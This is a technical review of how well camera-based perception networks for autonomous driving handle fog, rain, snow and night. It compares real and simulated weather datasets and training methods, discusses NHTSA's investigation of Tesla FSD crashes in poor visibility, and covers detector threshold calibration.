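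The annotators also had a clear-weather photograph of each scene, so they could label regions that nobody could identify from the bad-weather image alone. They marked these regions as unreadable, and one score gives a network credit for low confidence in them. When Sakaridis and colleagues supplied DeepLabv3+, a common segmenter, with the exact unreadable regions, this score rose from 59.2 to 67.1 percent at night but by only 1.5 points in rain and snow. When they used the network's own confidence instead, the score fell in every condition.

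ACDC covers one country and one model of camera. Each recording contains a single condition, so the dataset has no rain at night. The camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather, so comparing clear photographs with foggy ones also measures the effect of the glass.

*DAWN* (2020) is a collection of 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, snow, rain and sandstorms, with a box around each object. It is the only one of the three that includes airborne sand. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, count 1,027 released images and note that DAWN is not officially divided into training and test images. Two studies that report DAWN scores may therefore have used different photographs.

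In 2017, Sakaridis and colleagues published Foggy Driving, a set of 101 photographs, along with their simulated fog. According to Taylor and colleagues, only 33 have fine annotations, so a few cars can noticeably change a score.

### How much real photographs help

The usual score for labelling pixels is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that either assigned to it, and mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. If a scene has 100 pixels of pavement, and the network finds 80 of them but also labels 20 pixels of road as pavement, its score for pavement is 80/120, or 67 percent.

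Sakaridis and colleagues compared a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street scenes from German cities, with versions trained on ACDC. The table gives mIoU on ACDC's test photographs.

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
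| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| ACDC, all four | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |

With 400 labelled photographs of the test condition, the score rose by 23 to 34 points. The bad-weather photographs therefore contain much information that the clear-weather network did not use.

Learning about the weather accounts for only part of this gain. Training on a different condition brought between 24 and 85 percent of it. For example, the network trained on ACDC's daytime fog images scored almost 16 points higher at night than the Cityscapes network. The photographs of all four conditions share a camera, a country and a labelling procedure, and a network can adapt to those by training on any of the conditions. Real conditions may also prepare a network for one another better than most simulated corruptions do. A network trained on clear ACDC photographs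 would have helped separate these explanations, but those photographs originally had no labels.

Measured by gains over the Cityscapes network, training on other conditions helps more at night than night training helps in those conditions. Training on the other conditions added 13 to 21 points at night, while night training added 6 to 13 points in the other conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that night training transfers better, because the night-trained network scores higher in the other conditions than the other networks score at night. But the networks trained without night images all score lowest at night, so comparing raw scores favors the night-trained network.

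### Do simulated corruptions predict real performance?

Simulated corruptions could still be useful for testing, even if they are poor training material. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many segmenters trained on Cityscapes, both on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity level 3. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

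| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains, which is 75 percent for snow, 12 percent for fog and 7 percent for night. The fog and night results may be weak because ImageNet-C's fog doesn't thicken with distance and its brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. Simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does, which is harder to explain. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that simulated frost, a partly transparent picture laid over the scene, changes an image in a way moderately similar to real fog.

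They conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a similar analysis. But their own correlations for fog and night are too weak to support it.

Even a strong correlation between simulated and real scores would not show that a training gain carries over to real weather. Suppose five networks score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent on simulated fog and 20, 28, 36, 44 and 52 percent on real fog, a correlation of 1. The middle network is then trained on the simulated fog, and its simulated score rises from 50 to 65 percent while its real score stays at 36. The correlation across the five networks is still 0.92, although none of the gain transferred. The line fitted to the original scores would predict a real score of 48 percent for the retrained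 network, which is 12 points too high.

This can happen because the correlation mostly reflects differences between networks. A larger or better-designed network tends to do better on every kind of image, so its simulated and real scores are both higher. Training on one simulator's output can instead teach a network that simulator's peculiarities. Agnihotri and colleagues did not compare networks before and after such training. They also correlated raw scores rather than the drop from each network's clear-weather score, so a network's general quality affects both its simulated and real results.

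A model that is better in general is not always more robust, however. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, HRNet trained only on Cityscapes scored 80.4 percent on Cityscapes but 35.3 percent on ACDC. The older DeepLabv2, also trained only on Cityscapes, scored 38.0 percent on ACDC, although HRNet scored 20 points higher when both were trained on ACDC.

### Simulated fog and rain as training data

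Sakaridis and colleagues reported in 2017 that training on simulated fog significantly improved performance on Foggy Driving. For cars, average precision rose from 30.5 to 35.3 percent on the 33 finely annotated photographs, according to Taylor and colleagues' summary. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) used 25,000 street scenes that were entirely computer-generated. They report better results than earlier methods on real fog in and around Zurich, and a further improvement when they added the older simulated data.

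The evidence for the 2017 method is weaker on ACDC's larger set of foggy photographs. The method's network scored 45.6 percent there, compared with 46.4 percent for RefineNet, a segmenter trained only on clear images. The two may differ in more than their training data, so the small gap means little, but a gain of several points should have been visible if it had carried over to these photographs. A later method, which used newer simulated fog and photographs of real fog around Zurich, scored 51.2 percent. It is unclear whether the real fog caused the improvement, because another method, adapted to night photographs instead of fog, scored 50.7 percent on the same images.

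Assion and colleagues tested performance in rain, starting with a DeepLabv3 segmenter trained on BDD100K. It scored 61.4 percent on that dataset's validation images and 50.7 percent on ACDC's rainy photographs. They then applied seven effects, each at five strengths, to the same 1,820 clear-weather images and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each of the 35 resulting sets. The table gives the mIoU of 25 of these copies on photographs of real rain.

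| Effect added to training images | 1 (mildest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| Wet street, with lens drops at levels 4 and 5 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 51.2 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| Dense fog | 50.7 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Several rain effects combined | 50.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.4 |

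The best copy gained 1.4 points, but that figure is probably too high because Assion and colleagues picked the best of each run's 30 epochs using the same rainy photographs as in the final comparison. They also didn't fine-tune a copy on the unaltered images. Fine-tuning on images with added sun glare raised the score in rain by up to 0.6 points, so some of the gain from streaks may have nothing to do with rain.

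The strongest combination of simulated streaks, reflections, fog and drops on the lens did worst, lowering the score by 2.3 points, even though all four occur in real rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues similarly found that training on mild simulated rain worked better than training on heavy rain. The strongest combination may hide so much of the scene that the original labels no longer fit, or it may look unlike any real rain.

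Assion and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They measured the distance between each altered set and ACDC's rain images with FID, which compares two collections of images by the average and variation of their features inside a pretrained network. Sets farther from ACDC's rain tended to give lower scores, with a correlation of −0.77. But the rain streaks that scored best were at a distance of 126.0, slightly farther than the original BDD100K training images at 124.1. FID may therefore be more useful for rejecting bad simulations than for choosing among reasonable ones.

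### Generated videos and photographs

Diffusion models can produce more convincing weather than overlays can. Hu and colleagues added frames from their video generator to the training data of a camera-only version of BEVFusion, a network that locates objects in three dimensions. Its mean average precision on real recordings from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, rose from 35.5 to 37.5 percent.

This result is weak evidence of a gain in bad weather. The test recordings include sunny scenes as well as rain and night, and Hu and colleagues give only the combined gain. Before the addition, the detector scored 34 percent in rain and 18 percent at night, so night had the most room for improvement, but the gain could have come entirely from daytime scenes. nuScenes has no fog or snow. The study also doesn't compare the generated frames with ordinary augmentation, and the generator had learned what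 bad weather looks like from real photographs in ACDC.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tried to avoid that dependence. Their full procedure has four steps:

1. The CARLA simulator produces a drive in clear weather and replays it with the same traffic in fog, rain or darkness.
2. A diffusion model makes the simulated pictures look more realistic and adds snow, which CARLA lacks.
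3. A program blends the two versions and relies more on the simulator for objects that the diffusion model draws badly, such as cyclists.
4. A translation network learns from the matching clear and bad-weather pictures, then converts real clear photographs from ACDC.

Real bad weather still has a small part in this. To match colours, the program uses 20 unlabelled photographs of each condition from ACDC.

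The perception network was REIN, a segmenter that keeps a large pretrained network frozen and trains small added modules. Shapiro and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled clear photographs from ACDC, with or without extra images, and repeated each experiment ten times. "Plain augmentation" means fixed operations such as colour shifts, blur and overlays. Scores are mIoU on ACDC's validation photographs.

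| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clear | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Real clear, plain augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Real clear, plain augmentation, generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real clear and real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

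The paper highlights a gain of 1.4 points overall and 2.7 points at night, but plain augmentation alone gained 2.8 points at night. Adding generated weather to plain augmentation changed the score by no more than about half a point in any of the four bad conditions, and the largest change was a loss. On clear photographs, however, the generated images added 3.5 points. They may have helped by making the training data more varied rather than by teaching the classifier to handle fog or snow.

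More realistic generated images did not improve detection much either. Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on several versions of their images and measured its average precision in bad weather. The detector scored 33.3 percent with plain augmentation, 33.9 percent with images from the translation network trained without the diffusion model, and 32.5 and 32.8 percent with images from the two versions trained with it. Training on real bad-weather images gave 39.1 percent.

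Judging by the segmentation table, much of the large gain on ACDC in 2021 probably came from learning the dataset's camera and streets. REIN had already learned these from the clear photographs, and photographs of real bad weather then added only 2 to 6 points, compared with 23 to 34 points for DeepLabv3+. However, REIN was also a much stronger network to begin with.

### Large pretrained networks

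On ACDC's bad-weather test photographs, Shapiro and colleagues report 78.57 percent, close to the 78.8 percent they cite for SoMA, a method with no weather generator. SoMA splits the weights of a large pretrained network into components using singular value decomposition, a standard way of ranking the parts of a matrix by size. It trains only the smaller components and freezes the rest, so that the network keeps most of what it learned before training on driving scenes.

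Both methods start from large pretrained networks, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether generated weather or pretraining helps more. REIN scores 77.6 percent without generated images, and VLTSeg, which fine-tunes a network pretrained on images and text, scores 77.9 percent. The new training data can account for at most about one point of the 78.57 percent, and some of that may come from ACDC's labelled clear photographs. Shapiro and colleagues list SoMA among the methods that adapt to unlabelled bad-weather photographs, but the technique doesn't require them, so the two methods may also have used different data.

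The figure of 78.57 percent also needs checking, because the paper gives the same score on clear validation photographs for the network trained without generated images. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Pretraining has made a much larger difference than any of the weather generators. HRNet, the best network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC's 1,600 labelled bad-weather photographs, scored 75.0 percent on the test set in 2021. REIN and VLTSeg now score higher without training on any of those photographs. A better pretrained network is therefore a good starting point for a segmenter meant to work in bad weather.

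The pretraining collections for these networks are so large that they probably include many pictures of fog, snow and night, so the results don't show that the networks can handle weather they have never seen. Night also remains difficult. After fine-tuning on clear ACDC photographs, REIN scored 83.5 percent in fog but 57.8 percent at night, and training on real night photographs raised the night score only to 62.1 percent. REIN and VLTSeg also rely on models with about 300 million weights, which may run too slowly on a car's computer.

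### What does an adversary add on real images?

Rusak, Calian, Martínez-Martínez and their colleagues tested adversarial training on simulated weather. Kotyan and Vargas used real driving scenes, but they added the bad weather with software and gave no separate score for photographs taken in real rain or snow. These experiments can't show whether the gains from the adversary hold in real bad weather.

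The closest tests use photographs with real differences in lighting, but none involves fog, rain or snow. On Wong and Kolter's photographs under changing lamps, training with the hardest codes worked about as well as training with random ones. On Robey and colleagues' real photographs of German traffic signs, gradient search did clearly better than random codes in one test and clearly worse in the other.

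Sakaridis and colleagues tested a different kind of adversary on real weather, using adversarial domain adaptation. A discriminator is trained to predict, from a segmenter's internal features or outputs, whether an image comes from the clear or the bad-weather collection. The segmenter is trained to make the two collections indistinguishable to the discriminator, while also learning its task from labelled clear images. Unlike a weather generator, the discriminator doesn't make the images harder. The method needs real photographs of bad weather, but no labels for them.

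The table compares four such methods with FDA, which uses a fixed mathematical rule to make the clear images look more like the bad-weather ones. All use the same basic network and adapt to one condition at a time.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| AdaptSegNet (adversarial) | 31.8 | 29.7 | 49.0 | 35.3 |
| ADVENT (adversarial) | 32.9 | 31.7 | 44.3 | 32.1 |
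| CLAN (adversarial) | 39.0 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 37.7 |
| SIM (adversarial) | 36.6 | 28.0 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| FDA (fixed rule) | 39.5 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| Training on labelled bad weather | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |

FDA did best of the five in every condition, gaining 6 to 9 points. The four adversarial methods raised some scores and lowered others, and all did worse in snow than the network without adaptation. Their designers developed them mainly to adapt networks from computer-game images to real photographs, and Sakaridis and colleagues left their settings unchanged, so better tuning might help. The discriminator may also have picked up differences other than weather. Cityscapes shows German cities, while ACDC includes Swiss motorways and countryside, and making the two datasets' features indistinguishable could erase differences that the segmenter needs.

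These results give reason to doubt that an adversary must help, but they don't apply directly to joint adversarial training or fixed-generator search. To measure the effect of a search, researchers would need to train one group of networks on random codes and another on the hardest codes from the same generator, with the same computing time, and test both on ACDC's real photographs. They should add a third group trained with plain augmentation, since generated weather added so little to it in Shapiro and colleagues' test. If the search contributes less than a point, they would need many runs to detect it. None of the studies above included this comparison, so the adversary's contribution on real bad weather hasn't been measured.

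### Weather around the object

A generator can make a car harder to detect without changing its outline. *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related effect in detectors that combine LiDAR measurements from two roadside units. When Ma and colleagues deleted only measurement points outside the labelled objects, one detector lost 72 of its 326 correct detections. Restoring the detector's internal features around the objects to their values before the deletion recovered 71 of the 72 detections.

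Their method corrects the detector's output instead of changing the training images. A small network proposes slight corrections to the detector's candidate boxes, and a second model ranks the old and new boxes by how well they fit the measurements. In real rain, snow and freezing rain, average precision for cars rose from 25.7 to 29.9 percent. Two methods that retrained the whole detector to resist corrupted measurements reached 27.6 and 29.1 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence that robust training without an adversary can help in real weather. In rain alone, though, all three retrained detectors did worse than the original.

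It is unclear whether the same effect occurs with cameras. If it does, a generator has to preserve the objects' outlines and also produce realistic weather around them.

### Missed objects and false alarms

Average precision summarises a detector's performance over many confidence thresholds, but a car has to use just one. A threshold that is too high makes the car miss pedestrians, and one that is too low makes it react to objects that aren't there. A gain of one or two points in average precision doesn't measure how either error changes in fog or at night.

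Good calibration doesn't solve this. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the calibration error of three YOLO detectors was about 1.4 percent at night, slightly lower than in clear weather, even though their detection scores had fallen by more than half. The measure uses only the boxes a detector outputs, so a pedestrian the detector misses completely doesn't count. DETR, a transformer-based detector, was poorly calibrated in all conditions, with an error of 44 percent in clear weather and 58 percent at night.

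The same study's rain results warrant some caution because the rain set may include photographs from outside ACDC. The study lists 1,661 rainy ACDC images, but ACDC as published contains only 1,000.

Taylor and colleagues start from the misses. They leave the detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and choose a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather, using labelled photographs of that weather. If R(τ) is the average share of objects missed at threshold τ on n calibration images, they choose the highest τ that satisfies

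n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted share of misses. With α = 0.2 and 100 images, R(τ) can be at most 0.192. The small margin ensures that the expected share of misses on a new image stays within 20 percent, provided that the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images.

On DAWN, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Reducing those misses to 20 percent caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so no threshold gives this detector both few misses and few false alarms at night.

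## What do road tests and crash investigations add?

Crash investigations show that a driver-assistance system can be nearly blind without warning the driver, a problem that image benchmarks rarely measure. The US road-safety regulator is investigating nine such crashes involving Tesla's camera-only system. Tests of whole cars and the regulator's documents don't reveal how manufacturers trained their networks, so they can't confirm or refute the value of adversarial training, but they do show which problems a better classifier wouldn't solve.

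### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). On the same day, in a second document with the same title, it opened an engineering analysis and raised the number of vehicles covered from about 2.4 million to an estimated 3,203,754. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

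The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. In those that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, where alerts were also late or missing. In "each of these crashes", FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The quoted phrase could refer to all nine crashes or only to those found in Tesla's answers.

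The detector missed a vehicle, and the monitor that should have detected the poor visibility did not warn the driver in time. Training on harder weather might help the detector track a car in somewhat thicker fog, but it would not necessarily improve the monitor.

Tesla introduced the monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, after it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is weaker than saying the update would have prevented them.

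In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another is for all material underlying an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA also asks whether public statements such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate.

In the request most relevant to training, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training data for two versions of the visibility monitor, and how often each version was right or wrong. This suggests that the monitor is a trained classifier. NHTSA also asks for ten random training examples of each condition, which might show whether Tesla used photographs or generated images. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for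 EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of them. Searches up to early December 2026 found no recall and no sign that the agency had closed the case.

Nine crashes can't establish how often FSD fails in poor visibility without the distance driven in fog, glare and dust, and NHTSA has asked only for total mileage in each driving mode. The count may also be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. The investigation concerns conditions that a car can't clear for itself. NHTSA notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, so the investigation provides little evidence about ordinary night driving, which was the hardest condition for detectors in tests on real photographs.

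### Six cars in a climate chamber

The Belgian motoring organisation Touring and its German counterpart, ADAC, tested six cars in a chamber that produced heavy rain and dense fog. The scenarios included a pedestrian crossing in front of the car at low speed. Nearly all the cars failed in dense fog, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

The BYD Seal had trouble in almost every condition and gave the driver little information about its limits. The Mercedes CLA did well in fog but had trouble in light rain, so good performance in one kind of weather did not guarantee it in another. Subaru's car stood out for its clear alerts when its systems were not working properly. The Tesla Model Y gave consistent warnings but did not always avoid a collision in fog.

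Tesla's result seems to conflict with the late alerts in the US crashes, but the dense, steady fog in a chamber is probably easier to detect than a sudden cloud of dust or a low sun around a bend. The software may also have differed. The news report doesn't include the number of runs, the speeds or the visibility in metres, so its results are not detailed enough to rank the cars.

### Recognising a stop sign in time

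A car has to recognise an object while it can still stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a test around this requirement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

d = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. At 48.3 km/h (30 miles per hour) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

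In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at this speed in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects near the sign. A second set of 1,056 scenarios covered more extreme weather and more obstructions. Five detectors, trained on everyday photographs, looked for the sign. A scenario counted as safe if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and did not drop below 0.75 afterwards.

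Many scenarios met this standard. Among the weather settings, fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe several failures in detail, including these five:

| Weather | Object partly hiding the sign | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Ambulance | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Rain at night | Ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
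| Rain by day | Ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rain and fog at night | Ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme rain and fog, low sun | Tree | 0.70 | 19.6 m, then unstable until about 8 m |

The parked ambulance caused most of the delay in the first four cases. On a clear day it reduced the recognition distance to 13.6 metres, and bad weather reduced it by only another one to three metres. A generator that changes the weather but not the layout of the street would never produce this failure, because it would not add an ambulance in front of the sign.

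Recognition at 13.6 metres is far too late, because the car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time and reaches the sign at almost full speed. The classifier's confidence can also fall as the car gets closer. In the rainy night scene, it rose to 0.68 at 16.6 metres, then dropped to 0.55 at 13.6 metres. A car that brakes only while confidence is high might release the brakes at that point.

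The test is too strict in averaging the confidence of five detectors. If four are 90 percent confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is only 72 percent and the scenario fails, although a car using one of the other four might have stopped. The test is too lenient in rain, because its limit of 25.55 metres assumes a dry road. A car that recognised the sign at 30 metres would pass but fail to stop in time on wet asphalt. Vassilev and colleagues also ran a much smaller set of experiments with a real test vehicle, which confirmed the general pattern. They did not compare detectors with and without training on bad weather.

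### What training cannot repair

Training cannot recover light that never reached the camera, as when dense fog removes nearly all contrast between a car and the road. In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, it claimed, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results. Working from the sensor's raw counts might help a little by preserving faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover light that fog has scattered away or separate two objects when glare has driven all their pixels to the maximum value.

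A network can learn to ignore a dirty patch on the lens, but it can't recognise a pedestrian completely hidden by the patch. The car needs a way to clean the lens, or a second camera covering the same area. Snow and ice can block radar sensors too.

Wrong judgements of visibility are different because training can reduce them, but only if it is designed to. The loss used for joint adversarial training does not reward the system for recognising when fog is too thick to drive in, and a classifier whose guesses in fog are usually right may make the danger harder to notice.

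A weather generator could also supply training images for the monitor. The fog equation, for example, produces each image from a known attenuation coefficient, so the program can automatically label the image with its visibility in metres, and the monitor would learn to estimate that distance. It might do badly in real fog for the same reasons as a classifier trained on simulated fog, and none of the experiments described above included a monitor trained this way.

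### Warning the driver or slowing down

A warning helps only if it leaves time to act. Vassilev and colleagues put human reaction time at 0.5 to 2 seconds. By their formula, a driver who takes 2 seconds to respond at 113 km/h (70 miles per hour) needs 130 metres to stop on a dry road. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 100 metres away, an alert at the moment it appears comes too late for that driver to stop. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the poor visibility itself, before it can detect any obstacle.

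A driver who takes over also has to see through the same fog. Slowing down helps whoever is driving, and the stopping formula can convert a detection distance into a safe speed. If a detector recognises a sign only at 13.6 metres, a car with a one-second reaction time can stop within that distance from about 31 km/h on dry asphalt. At the 12.6 metres measured on the rainy night, it could stop on wet asphalt from only about 21 km/h. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which are required for such a calculation.

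A more sensitive monitor would also slow the car or warn the driver more often without cause. Brecht Vanhaelewyn, quoted by Welingelichte Kringen on the climate-chamber test, points out that drivers get used to false alarms and may then react too late to a real one. Unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA has asked which FSD updates reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

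### Radar and lidar

Radar measures distance with radio waves far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog barely weakens them. Lidar uses laser light, which droplets scatter much as they scatter visible light. Welingelichte Kringen reports that droplets can disturb lidar's lasers in fog, and Vassilev and colleagues note the same problem in heavy rain. Jalopnik's claim that low visibility has little effect on either sensor is therefore too optimistic for lidar.

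Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. Two sensors can indeed disagree, and the car then needs a rule for which to trust. A car that always trusts radar might brake for a metal sign above the road, but radar is no help in fog if the car always trusts the camera.

The climate-chamber results are a reason not to expect too much from radar, since nearly all the cars failed in dense fog even though most of the systems combine radar with cameras. This may be partly because pedestrians reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do. Radar might have helped more in the US crashes in which FSD missed a vehicle ahead. Jalopnik points out that Teslas built since the change don't have radar, so a recall could realistically change only their software.

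### Setting the detector's threshold

An engineer can also adjust the detector's confidence threshold. Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, which held misses to 20 percent but caused many false alarms at night.

If the detector proposes no matching box for an object, no threshold can recover it. Taylor and colleagues found that 11 to 18 percent of objects went undetected even when they kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001. These misses alone take up more than half of a 20 percent allowance for missed objects. Reducing them requires a better detector or another sensor, so training on difficult weather could help most by reducing these misses.

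Separate thresholds also require the car to detect the weather. The camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. A car that relied on one could apply its clear-weather threshold in fog, much as Tesla's monitor did not detect poor visibility.

Their newer method does not need to identify the weather. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and a second model estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, while discarding it costs λp, so the car should keep it when

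p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the car keeps every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1 percent. This rule works well only if the probabilities are accurate. In DAWN's fog images, about 17 percent of the boxes near that cutoff were real objects, so the model's probabilities there were too low and the rule discarded some boxes it should have kept.

With λ fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather had almost no advantage over a single threshold. The combined penalty for misses and false alarms was between 2 percent lower and 3 percent higher. Separate thresholds are useful for holding misses to the same limit in all weather, but not for keeping the same balance between misses and false alarms. Taylor and colleagues plan to extend the new rule with a limit on misses for each condition.
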